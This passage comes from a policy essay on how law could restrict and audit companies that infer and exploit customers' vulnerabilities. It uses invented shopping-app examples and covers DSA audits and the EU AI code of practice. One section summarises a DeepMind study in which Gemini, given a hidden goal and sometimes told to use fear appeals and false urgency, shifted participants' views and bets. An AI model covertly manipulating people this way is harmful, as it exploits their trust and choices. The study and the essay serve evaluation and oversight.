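| Ban with an exception for protection | Only to protect the customer | Protect her, but never sell or market to her |
| Control of use alone | Yes | Anything except exploit her |
| Right to reasonable inferences | Yes, if it can justify doing so beforehand | Whatever it has justified |
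| Duty of loyalty | Yes | Nothing that conflicts with her interests |

### The case for acting early

Exploitation is hard to prove when every customer sees a different screen and the company holds the records. If the law banned scoring customers' psychological vulnerability, an authority would only have to find the score.

The harm also consists of many small losses spread across many users, so a rule that applies only after someone suffers a serious loss will not cover most of the money a company earns from the small ones.

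A profile can also outlast the purpose for which a company made it. California's attorney general and one of his deputies, Bonta and Lee (2022), in *Opinion No. 20-303*, describe an inference as one more item that can be "bought, sold, traded, and exploited beyond the consumer's power of control". They add that consumers can almost never see what a business has inferred or from what. Suppose that in any given year there is a 5% chance that a company holding impulsivity scores is sold, changes its policy or suffers a leak. The chance that this happens at least once in ten years is

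1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

A ban on misuse would still bind a new owner, but somebody would have to detect the misuse and prove it again.

### Inferences as regulated data in American states

Apart from the FTC's orders against brokers that sold sensitive audience segments, the American precedents come mainly from the states.

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask a business what personal information it has collected about them. A state legislator asked whether this includes the business's own conclusions about them. Bonta and Lee answered that it does, on two conditions. The business must have drawn the inference from a type of information that the Act lists, such as purchases or online activity, and it must use the inference to build a profile of the person. The Act's description of such a profile includes "psychological trends" and "predispositions". A shop that scores a customer's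 impulsivity must therefore show her the score if she asks. It does not have to disclose a full postal code that it worked out to deliver her parcel and then deleted. The shop may keep its scoring formula secret if the formula is a trade secret, but it cannot refuse a request just by calling something a trade secret.

This right does not let her stop the scoring. She may not be able to erase the score either, because the opinion describes the right to delete as covering information a business collects *from* consumers, whereas the right to know covers information *about* them. She also cannot sue a company that ignores her request, since the Act allows private lawsuits only over certain data breaches.

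The Washington State Legislature's *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) also regulates inference. It defines "collect" to include "infer" and "derive", so its consent rule applies as soon as a company infers someone's health status. Accepting broad terms of use does not count as consent, nor does agreement obtained through deceptive design. Both the state and private claimants can enforce the law.

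*Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* (Washington State Attorney General's Office, 2025) illustrates the rule with a retailer that, according to 2012 press reports, gave shoppers a "pregnancy prediction score" based on their purchases. The score is protected health data even though the purchases are not. Likewise, a record of buying toilet paper or non-prescription medicine is unprotected until a company uses it to infer something about the buyer's health.

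That guidance also shows how a company could avoid the law, which covers data only if the company processes them to identify someone's health status. A retailer could train a model only to maximise sales, and the model might soon show prams to pregnant women without any variable for pregnancy. The retailer would have a good argument that it had never inferred a pregnancy. The law also does not treat a transfer of data in a merger or bankruptcy as a sale. The buyer of the business therefore needs no signed authorisation, though it does need consent for any purpose that customers have not been told about.

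Newer statutes protect neural data, meaning information obtained by measuring the nervous system. *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the laws of California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana. More have followed, according to Law360's *What To Know As State 'Neural Data' Privacy Laws Emerge*. California excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information", and Montana excludes physical effects such as pupil dilation and breathing rate. An impulsivity score from a brain-sensing headset might therefore be protected in both states, while the same score from taps and returned parcels would not be. Victory objects that information about someone's emotions is no less sensitive when it comes from their heart rate or browsing history.

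California's law gives sensitive information heightened protection only when a business collects or processes it to infer characteristics about a person (Spivack and Victory, 2025, *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025*). Because the protection depends on the company's purpose, it again favours a company that has not labelled what its model learns.

Some bills introduced in early 2026 are closer to bans. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) describes an Alabama bill that would prohibit marketing to people based on their neural data without their consent. A California bill would stop employers from using surveillance tools that infer whether workers are engaged in legally protected activity.

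### What a rough signal is worth

How much harm a ban would prevent and how much good it would sacrifice depend partly on how accurate the inferences are. In an invented example, 3% of 1,000,000 users have a trait that makes them easy to pressure. A test for the trait flags 80% of the people who have it (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 90% of the people who don't (its specificity).

| | Have the trait | Do not have it | Total |
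|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24,000 | 97,000 | 121,000 |
| Not flagged | 6,000 | 873,000 | 879,000 |
| Total | 30,000 | 970,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about one flagged person in five has the trait. Even so, the test is valuable to a seller. Suppose that a high-pressure offer earns one euro on average from a person with the trait and nothing from anyone else, and that each offer costs ten cents. The seller's profit is then

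- with an offer to everyone: 30,000 − 100,000 = −70,000 euros
- with an offer to flagged users only: 24,000 − 12,100 = 11,900 euros.

The rough test makes an unprofitable tactic profitable. The seller also has little reason to worry about the 97,000 people the test flags by mistake, because most of them will ignore the offer.

A company that wants to protect people has to worry about classification errors. If it holds every flagged user's orders until morning, it inconveniences four people without the trait for each person it might help, and it misses another 6,000 who needed help. A stricter cutoff with, say, a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 99% would correctly flag 12,000 people and wrongly flag only 9,700, but it would miss 18,000 people who needed help.

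As with crisis detection in chatbots, the harm from a mistaken inference depends on the response to it, so a legal exception for protective inference should depend on how intrusive the response is as well as the company's motive.

### Bans with and without an exception for protection

A complete ban is the easiest rule to state, but it conflicts with existing legal duties. British gambling operators must look for signs of harmful play, and several American states require companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts. A ban limited to inferring impulsivity would avoid most of that conflict, but a company could evade it by renaming its score "responsiveness to time-limited offers".

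A ban on any output correlated with impulsivity, whatever the output is called, would prohibit far too much. According to the app's figures, when no timer is shown, impulsive customers buy on 4 visits in 100 and other customers on 2. A single purchase therefore doubles the odds that a customer is impulsive, and any accurate sales forecast reveals something about impulsivity. The company could comply only by making its forecasts less accurate, including those it uses to stock its warehouse.

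A company also can't always comply by deleting the trait from its model. In a model trained to maximise sales, information about impulsive people may be spread across many parameters that are also used for other predictions. Researchers can sometimes locate a trait inside a model, as Chen and colleagues did for users' age and social status in a chatbot, but removing it without affecting anything else is likely to be harder.

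An exception for protection would let the app compute the score to hide timers from impulsive customers, but would bar its marketing department from seeing the score. This would preserve much of the benefit and suits gambling well, but the marketing department could still find out who is impulsive. If the app hides timers from everyone who scores above 70, its log will show which customers never see a timer, and a sales model trained on that log could identify the impulsive ones. The restriction would therefore have to cover the record of protective measures as well as the score.

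A rule that permits AI systems to infer users' vulnerabilities for protection but not for sales is legally risky under American free-speech law. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that barred drug companies from using a doctor's prescribing records to market drugs to that doctor without the doctor's consent. Researchers and others could still use the records. The Court objected that the law singled out marketing and marketers, much as this rule would. It suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had allowed disclosure only in a few narrow circumstances, so a broader restriction might survive where a more targeted one failed.

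The state would have some good answers. Vermont was trying to shield trained professionals from open persuasion, whereas the app hides why it chose the moment. But the Court also regarded creating information as speech, and a company could cite that to challenge a ban on the inference itself. European companies can invoke freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but EU law already restricts the purposes for which companies can process personal data, so a similar challenge would probably be weaker.

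States have also hesitated over much narrower rules. In September 2026, Delaware prohibited the sale of sensitive data unless the sale is "strictly necessary" for something the consumer requested, according to MediaPost's *Delaware Governor Signs Law Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data* (2026). California's governor vetoed a comparable bill, calling its categorical ban "a step too far", as Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales* reports. Both measures concerned data sales, and barring a company from drawing conclusions from its own records would go much further.

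### Controlling use alone

Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, would leave companies free to infer vulnerabilities but restrict AI that is intended to change a person's behaviour through vulnerabilities inferred by profiling that person. The restriction would not cover techniques based on general knowledge of human psychology, partly because everybody sees them and the public can criticise them. Cohen also criticises the 2021 draft of the AI Act for protecting only listed groups when machine learning can find weaknesses in anyone.

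Cohen would also allow tools that people choose for their own goals, such as an app that helps someone drink less. Users would have to consent expressly to the techniques, with just enough friction to make them think. The company could not use those techniques in another context or for another purpose. This condition is essential because the app's data on when a person is most tempted to drink would also help a wine merchant sell to that person.

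Controlling use rather than banning the inference allows the gambling operator's safety team and the chatbot's crisis detection to continue, and it is less likely to stop harmless research. Cohen warns that a badly drafted prohibition would lead small companies, which cannot absorb large penalties, to abandon useful products. But if only use is controlled, the profile still exists and the authority still faces most of its problems of proof. The word "intended" would also make the rule easier to evade for a company with an implicit model. A rule that covered effects as well as intentions, as the final AI Act does, would work better.

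### Justifying an inference in advance

Control of use applies after a company has acted on a profile. In 2019, Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, proposed that companies should have to justify some inferences before they deploy them at scale. They call inferences "economy class" personal data, because people's GDPR rights to see, correct and delete them are weaker than their rights over the data they supplied. Their proposal covers "high-risk inferences". These either invade privacy or damage reputation, or are hard to verify and yet serve as the basis for important decisions. A company would have to explain

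1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

A person could then challenge the result. If a company wrongly infers that she owns her home, she can prove the error. If it predicts that she will default on a loan within five years, nobody can prove the prediction right or wrong, but she can argue that the company used irrelevant data or overlooked something. The company would have to consider her argument but would not have to change its conclusion. Wachter and Mittelstadt cite a German precedent, since repealed, which required credit scores to rest on scientifically sound methods and not on a person's address alone.

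For the shopping app, the second requirement matters most, because asking why a shop needs to know who is bad at waiting might stop the practice altogether. A company could meet the third requirement by improving its model, but a more accurate score only makes exploitation more precise. In the invented example, the stricter cutoff raises the share of correct flags from 20% to 55%, and the seller still earns 12,000 − 2,170 = 9,830 euros. Insisting on accuracy would therefore cost the seller only about a sixth of its profit.

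The effect of requiring companies to justify an inference would depend on who judges the justification. Wachter and Mittelstadt say that companies should not be the only ones assessing invasiveness and proportionality. If nobody else had the power to reject a justification, it could become another document that companies write and file.

They argue more broadly that the law should pay more attention to the outputs of data processing and less to whether the inputs identify anyone. They discuss a hypothetical shopping trolley that recommends products based on what is in it and how fast someone is pushing it. The trolley can adapt to a hurried shopper without knowing who she is, so her data protection rights may not apply. An app that reacted to the speed of an anonymous visitor's taps would present the same problem.

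### A duty of loyalty

Some American scholars would regulate the relationship between the company and the customer. Jack Balkin argues that companies that gather intimate information should be "information fiduciaries", with duties similar to those of doctors and lawyers but less extensive. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose a duty of loyalty, which would bar a company from processing data or designing its technology in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust it.

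The duty would apply however the company learned of a weakness, even if the customer typed it into a chat. It would allow protective inference. Balkin believes the duty is consistent with the First Amendment, since a state can punish a lawyer for using a client's secrets against the client. That argument might overcome an objection based on *Sorrell*, if courts accepted that an online shop is enough like a lawyer.

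Lina Khan and David Pozen have objected that directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a company whose profits depend on exploiting its users cannot easily be loyal to both. Legislators could put users' interests first, but they would then have to define what loyalty requires of a business that makes its money by selling things. A duty of loyalty is easier to justify for a companion chatbot that invites people to confide in it, because it is much more like a doctor or a lawyer than a shop, whose customers know it is trying to sell them something.

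### Whether companies must detect vulnerability in order to spare people

Industry groups argue that stronger protection for vulnerable people could lead to more profiling. *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026), published by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, an industry-funded think tank, points out that vulnerability changes over time. A person's health or finances can improve or worsen, and an advertisement may be harmful only to someone who is fighting an addiction. To avoid showing people harmful material while they are vulnerable, companies might continually infer their health, income and psychological traits. They might also avoid technologies that protect privacy, since these would hide the information needed for such inferences. The think tank would prefer the law to define unfair conduct and rely on categories it already protects.

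CCIA's *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026) reports the same argument from a discussion the trade association hosted in Brussels that September. Participants said that identifying vulnerability in a particular context would require companies to collect or infer more data than they do today, which would conflict with the GDPR's principle of data minimisation.

Consumer and digital rights groups had already argued that companies have this information. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, published in March 2026, says that companies trade profiles with labels such as "eating disorder" and "fragile senior". EDRi's *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (2026) says that behavioural profiling is central to how online services make money and therefore exposes all users. On this view, the law would restrict knowledge that companies already exploit.

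This answers the objection well for an advertising network or a data broker, but less well for a small shop, which may hold only orders and addresses. It is also unclear how common such profiles are. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership notes that the European Commission's figure of 37% refers to consumers who had the *impression* that a company knew their vulnerabilities and used them commercially. That criticism is fair, although people who cannot see their profiles can report little more than impressions.

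The objection is strongest against a rule that requires special treatment for vulnerable people, because a company cannot provide it without finding out who they are. It is much weaker against a rule that forbids companies to use weaknesses they have inferred, because a shop that keeps no profiles already complies. In its proposal, published after both industry texts, the Commission partly accepts the objection by stating that the proposed bans on certain advertisements and prices do not oblige traders to process additional data.

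Companies can also protect people without identifying them. BEUC wants personalisation switched off by default, and *Digital Fairness in the EU*, by the American digital rights group EFF, recommends limiting data use by default instead of introducing invasive age checks. If the shopping app in the invented example removed its timers for everybody, it would protect all 30,000 people with the trait, including the 6,000 whom the test misses, without scoring anyone. Some customers who enjoy short sales would lose them.

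Default protection does not work where the product is the danger. A gambling operator cannot protect addicted customers by withdrawing its bets from everyone, so it has to detect which customers are in trouble. A company with an implicit sales model also needs some measure of impulsivity to find out whether the model puts more pressure on impulsive people, but it could measure a sample of volunteers instead of scoring every customer.

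### Which rules would reach the shopping app

| Option | The app with a stored score | The app with only a sales model |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the inference | Yes, as soon as it computes the score | Probably not, unless the ban is so broad that it covers ordinary forecasts |
| Ban with an exception for protection | Yes, if it computes or uses the score for sales | Probably not, for the same reason |
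| Control of use alone | Yes, with proof that the score sets the timing of offers | Only if the rule covers effects as well as intentions |
| Right to reasonable inferences | Yes, and the purpose would be hard to justify | Perhaps, if a forecast of who gives in to pressure counts as high-risk |
| Duty of loyalty | Yes | Yes, with proof that the model works against customers' interests |

The ban with an exception for protection seems the best choice for the explicit score, where constitutional law permits it. The company has no good reason to give its marketing department a measure of people's self-control, and an authority could enforce the rule without proving that any customer was harmed. The exception would still let the app use the score to protect impulsive customers.

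The same ban could make matters worse if it were the only rule. The company would delete the score, train a model to maximise sales, and keep much of the profit with less evidence on file. Legislators would also need a rule on effects, whether they framed it as control of use or as loyalty. To enforce that rule, the authority would have to show that the timers go mostly to customers who later cancel or return what they bought, and that those customers would have bought less without the timers. It could show this without finding impulsivity anywhere in the software.

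## How such inference could be audited

An auditor, meaning here anyone outside the company who checks a system against a stated standard, could use five methods to gather such evidence.

| Method | Access it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data fields, audience segments and training objectives | Databases, documents and code | Weaknesses that a model exploits without naming them |
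| Reviewing internal experiments | Test results and the logs behind them | Effects the company never measured |
| Paired test accounts | Ordinary customer accounts | The reason for a difference, and its effect on real people |
| Simulated vulnerable users | Conversations with the chatbot | Behaviour that appears only with real people or over months |
| Probes of a model's internal representation of its user | The model's internal calculations | Traits nobody thought to look for |

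### The company's own files

The simplest check is to read the list of fields in a shopping app's customer database and ask what each one is for. The names of audience segments can be as revealing as a stored vulnerability score, since a segment called "late-night fast buyers" contains largely the same people the score would flag. The auditor would also ask for the training objective, the quantity the software learns to increase. Training on sales without deducting returns rewards a model for pressuring people into purchases they will return. This is only a warning sign, because many shops train on sales without pressuring anyone.

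Audits of such inference can easily check only the labels. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors of four large platforms tested compliance with the Digital Services Act's ban on targeting advertisements by special-category data. YouTube's auditors confirmed that advertisers could not select sensitive categories as targeting options. TikTok's auditors tested whether the moderation system blocked advertisements containing forbidden keywords. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditors noted that a contract made someone else responsible for the data in an advertiser's campaign. None of these checks would detect a combination of permitted options that selects much the same people as a forbidden one.

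Internal experiments are better evidence of effects. An auditor with the logs from the app's A/B test could repeat the comparison for customers who return most of what they buy, and could count returns as well as sales. If the company never withheld the timer from those customers, someone would have to order a new experiment. Customers and consumer groups also cannot simply ask a company for such records, though the European Commission used TikTok's internal data and documents for its findings on addictive design (Slaughter and May, 2026).

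### A test with 4,000 scripted accounts

An auditor can work without the company's cooperation by creating paired test accounts that differ in one respect and comparing what the service shows them. Solarova and colleagues outline a test with two groups of scripted users with the same interests, one aged 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25. Each scripted user would spend up to an hour a day on a platform for 20 days, and the auditor would count the advertisements that matched that user's interests.

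In a hypothetical test of the shopping app, an auditor sets up 4,000 accounts and randomly assigns half to imitate impulsive shoppers, buying within seconds and cancelling soon afterwards. The other 2,000 are used to view the same products at the same hours, but without rushing. After a month, the auditor opens the app once on every account. A pressing offer, with a discount and a countdown, appears on 180 of the impulsive accounts (9%) and 120 of the others (6%).

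The difference of three percentage points could be luck. Its standard error, which measures how much such a difference would typically vary if the auditor repeated the test, is

√(0.09 × 0.91 / 2,000 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0083,

or about 0.83 points. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives

z = 3 / 0.83 ≈ 3.6.

If the app ignored impulsive behaviour, a gap this large in either direction would occur in about three of every 10,000 tests, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

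With only 200 accounts a side, the same percentages would mean 18 offers against 12. The standard error would be about 2.6 points and z about 1.1, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. The auditor would need roughly 1,200 accounts a side to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a three-point difference at the conventional threshold of z = 1.96.

An inconclusive test is also easy to misread. Solarova and colleagues suggest concluding that a platform profiles minors unless they see significantly fewer personalised advertisements than adults. Under that rule, a platform that protects minors could fail just because the auditor used too few accounts. It is at least as tempting to make the opposite mistake and clear a company because a small test found nothing.

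The calculation assumes that the accounts are independent. If the app detects that 500 of them share a payment card, it may treat them as one customer or block them all. Accounts that simulate impulsive shoppers also have to buy things. If each one ordered four jackets at 60 euros, the auditor would tie up 480,000 euros until the refunds arrived. An auditor who compared 20 kinds of offer should expect about one to cross the conventional threshold for statistical significance by chance, and so should choose the main comparison beforehand.

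### From different treatment to harm

The hypothetical result shows that the app responds to impulsive behaviour, but not why. The company may have a rule about impulsivity, or its model may have learned that quick buyers like discounts. The test also provides no evidence about the last two of the five steps from log to harm, because a scripted account has no real user who could regret a purchase or miss a rent payment.

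The size of the gap is also an unreliable measure of the problem. If the scripts imitate impulsive people badly, few of the accounts will score above 70, and the test will understate how differently the app treats real customers. Even if the test finds no gap, the app could still be harmful, because a timer shown equally to everyone may do the most damage to those who are worst at waiting.

To show harm, an auditor would need real customers' returns, complaints and late payments, with and without the timer. Only the company can supply those records. *Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026), a policy brief written before the Commission's proposal, recommends reversing the burden of proof in unfair-practice cases. It quotes an earlier proposal under which a trader would have to explain any sign of an unfair practice and disclose the relevant evidence. A paired test with a z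 of 3.6 seems a good candidate for such a sign. It would justify making the company disclose its logs, though it would not prove that the company broke the law.

### Invented users and internal probes

For a chatbot, the auditor can have a language model play both vulnerable and healthy users and compare the replies they receive. The training experiment by Williams and colleagues showed that an average over all users is not enough. Simulating users is inexpensive and exposes no vulnerable person to a harmful reply.

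Testing with simulated users has a weakness, which is that they do not talk like real people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that a chatbot used manipulative phrases at higher rates with simulated users than with people. Such a test could therefore exaggerate a problem. It could also miss one that develops only after months of conversation with the same user.

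A probe is a simple formula that estimates a user's trait from a model's internal calculations, as Chen and colleagues did for age and social status. To look for impulsivity, an auditor could ask volunteers to complete a questionnaire and then talk to the chatbot, fit the probe on data from half of them, and test it on the rest. To learn whether the trait also affects the chatbot's replies, the auditor would have to alter the model's internal representation of it, as Chen and colleagues did. A failed probe would not prove that the information is absent, since the model may represent impulsivity in a form that the probe cannot detect.

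### What Google DeepMind measured

Several AI developers mention manipulation in the documents they publish with new models, but Akbulut and colleagues consider the methods for measuring it limited. They describe their own methods in detail and used them to test Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The studies expand on results that Google published with the model in 2025.

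Participants first gave their view, on a scale from 0 to 100, of a public policy, a choice between two investments, or a choice between two food supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others discussed it with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. The researchers told Gemini to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear and false urgency in half of these conversations, and gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone in the rest. Afterwards participants gave their view again and decided whether to act on it, for example by staking part of a bonus on their investment.

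Gemini was most effective in the investment task. With either set of instructions, it reversed more people's views than the cards did and led more people to stake money. It was least effective on supplements, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened fewer people's existing views than the cards did. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may not reliably predict results in another.

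An auditor who only searched transcripts for manipulative phrases could rank two chatbots in the wrong order of influence. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative technique when the researchers had asked for such techniques, and 8.8% did when they had not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in their effect on people. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of mind, though this may have other causes.

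These experiments do not show how often Gemini manipulates ordinary users, because the researchers always gave it a hidden goal. The measure of influence also includes honest persuasion, and some of Gemini's advantage over the cards may come simply from having a conversation. Akbulut and colleagues leave to future research the cases that most concern legislators, which are the exploitation of vulnerable people and uses such as companionship and mental health.

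### Independent audits under Article 37

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to commission an independent audit every year at their own expense (Google, 2025, *DSA Audit Implementation Report*). They must give the auditor all relevant data, including data on their algorithms, and publish the report, although they may redact sensitive parts. On paper, this is the strongest regular access that any outsider has to systems that adapt to their users.

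The first audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which appeared at the end of 2024, were limited in what they assessed. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that Facebook's auditors skipped Article 25(1), the ban on manipulative interfaces, because the European Commission was already investigating Facebook. YouTube's auditors gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and TikTok's and LinkedIn's auditors included similar statements. Auditors also largely let the platforms define the law's vaguer terms. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), which studied the audits of nineteen services, also found significant problems in how auditors verified transparency practices.

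In the second round, the share of negative opinions on Article 25(1) fell from about 26% to 5%, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Half of the opinions were positive, 30% were positive with comments, and in 15% of cases the auditors could not reach a conclusion. The single negative opinion concerned a platform's infinite scroll and its time-limited promotional offers. An auditor has therefore objected to something close to the shopping app's timer, though KPMG does not report whether those offers varied between users.

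It is hard to know how much of the improvement reflects better design. KPMG, which itself audits platforms, observes that auditors disclose their testing methods inconsistently in the reports. Solarova and colleagues noticed that in the first round of audits, TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted they could not verify something, while YouTube received a positive conclusion for a claim about classifying minors that came with no accuracy figures. This pattern benefits platforms whose auditors express more confidence.

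Auditors checking compliance with the systemic-risk duties have mostly looked at whether a platform followed a proper procedure for assessing its risks. Albert, Sax and Helberger report that the platforms' assessments rarely address the risks of engagement-driven design and tend to focus on users who post harmful content. An auditor who checks only the procedure can approve an assessment that does not cover whether the feed exploits lonely people.

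### Researchers' access under Article 40

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers study public data from very large platforms, and lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data for work on systemic risks. The Commission adopted detailed rules for vetted access in 2025, as Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports.

Public data are of little use for studying personalised pressure. *Researchers Access to Public Data*, from the shopping platform SHEIN, lists product pages, prices, reviews, seller details, and redacted versions of the company's risk assessment and audit, but nothing that shows which customer saw which offer. A vetted researcher could ask for a sample of the offers shown to customers, with those customers' earlier purchases and returns but not their names. That would be enough to test whether high-pressure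 offers go mainly to people who later regret buying. It is still uncertain whether platforms will hand over such data without long disputes. KPMG found no negative audit opinions on Article 40 in the second round of audits, but it also found little testing.

Neither article would apply to the shopping app unless it became a very large marketplace.

### The code of practice and the AI Office

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) makes manipulation part of testing the models behind chatbots. Independent experts drafted it to help companies comply with the AI Act. It is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, but the Commission says most of the affected providers have signed it. Signatories must always assess four risks, including *harmful manipulation*, which the code defines as the strategic distortion of people's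 behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers "through persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting".

The definition fits a propaganda campaign better than a chatbot that keeps a few lonely people talking. But signatories must also consider other possible systemic risks, and the code's examples include risks to public mental health. A provider whose model made many users emotionally dependent would find it hard to ignore those risks.

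The code is more specific about access than the Digital Services Act. Evaluators should have, where appropriate, a model's internal activations, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation) and a version with the fewest safety measures. This access would be enough to run probes. Under the code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for evaluating most risks. Companies must bring in independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Companies may not store or analyse the evaluators' test conversations without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass the test.

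Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying duties. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists its powers, including requesting documents, obtaining access to models, and requiring changes or, in serious cases, a model's withdrawal. The office prefers to begin with technical discussions. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if the information it receives is insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can demand access to the source code. The Next Web reports that the maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, and that refusing a request for information is itself punishable. Employees can also report violations through a secure channel, which could be valuable when a model's database contains no suspicious field but its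 engineers have noticed which users it puts pressure on.

The shopping app's sales model is not a general-purpose model, so the code would not cover it. The code could apply to the language model behind the app's chat assistant, but that model's provider would not necessarily test how the shop had configured it for selling.

### Objections to audits

Auditors depend on the companies that pay them. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave it negative opinions on its systemic-risk duties, and X declined to follow the recommendations and hired another firm. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that the new auditor, BDO, withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating. The problem is that the platform chooses the replacement, not that it changes auditors, which some EU audit rules require. Solarova and colleagues mention rotating firms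 and publicly funded auditors as alternatives. A regulator could also appoint the auditor and charge the platform. Paired tests by universities or journalists provide a further check because the platform neither hires nor pays the testers.

Companies also object that an auditor could expose trade secrets. Confidentiality agreements address most of this concern, and the code of practice already requires them of external evaluators who need such information. Holznagel points out that the Digital Services Act lets a platform redact the public version of an audit but doesn't let the auditor skip the work. For the shopping app, the auditor could publish the difference in treatment without revealing the formula for the score.

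Privacy is a more serious objection, because tests of harm require records about real people when they are vulnerable. Scripted accounts avoid this problem but can't be used to measure harm, because no real person is using them. Auditors can reduce the risk to privacy by working inside the company's systems on records without names and taking away only totals for large groups. Where they need to know who is impulsive or lonely, they can ask volunteers. This protects everyone else's privacy, but people who volunteer for a study of impulsivity may differ from those who buy on impulse late at night.

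Finally, the system may have changed by the time the report appears. TikTok's auditors said they could not assess all the changes to its recommender systems during the period under review. Solarova and colleagues would run automated tests for weeks or months. Even occasional tests help if the company cannot predict them. Suppose that the shopping app presses impulsive customers in one week out of four. One test on a random day has a 25% chance of falling in such a week, while at least one of six independent tests does so with probability

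1 − 0.75⁶ ≈ 0.82.

Each test would still need enough accounts to detect the difference. The company would also have to keep old versions of its model and a record of the offers each produced, so an auditor could examine the version a customer was using when she fell behind on her rent.
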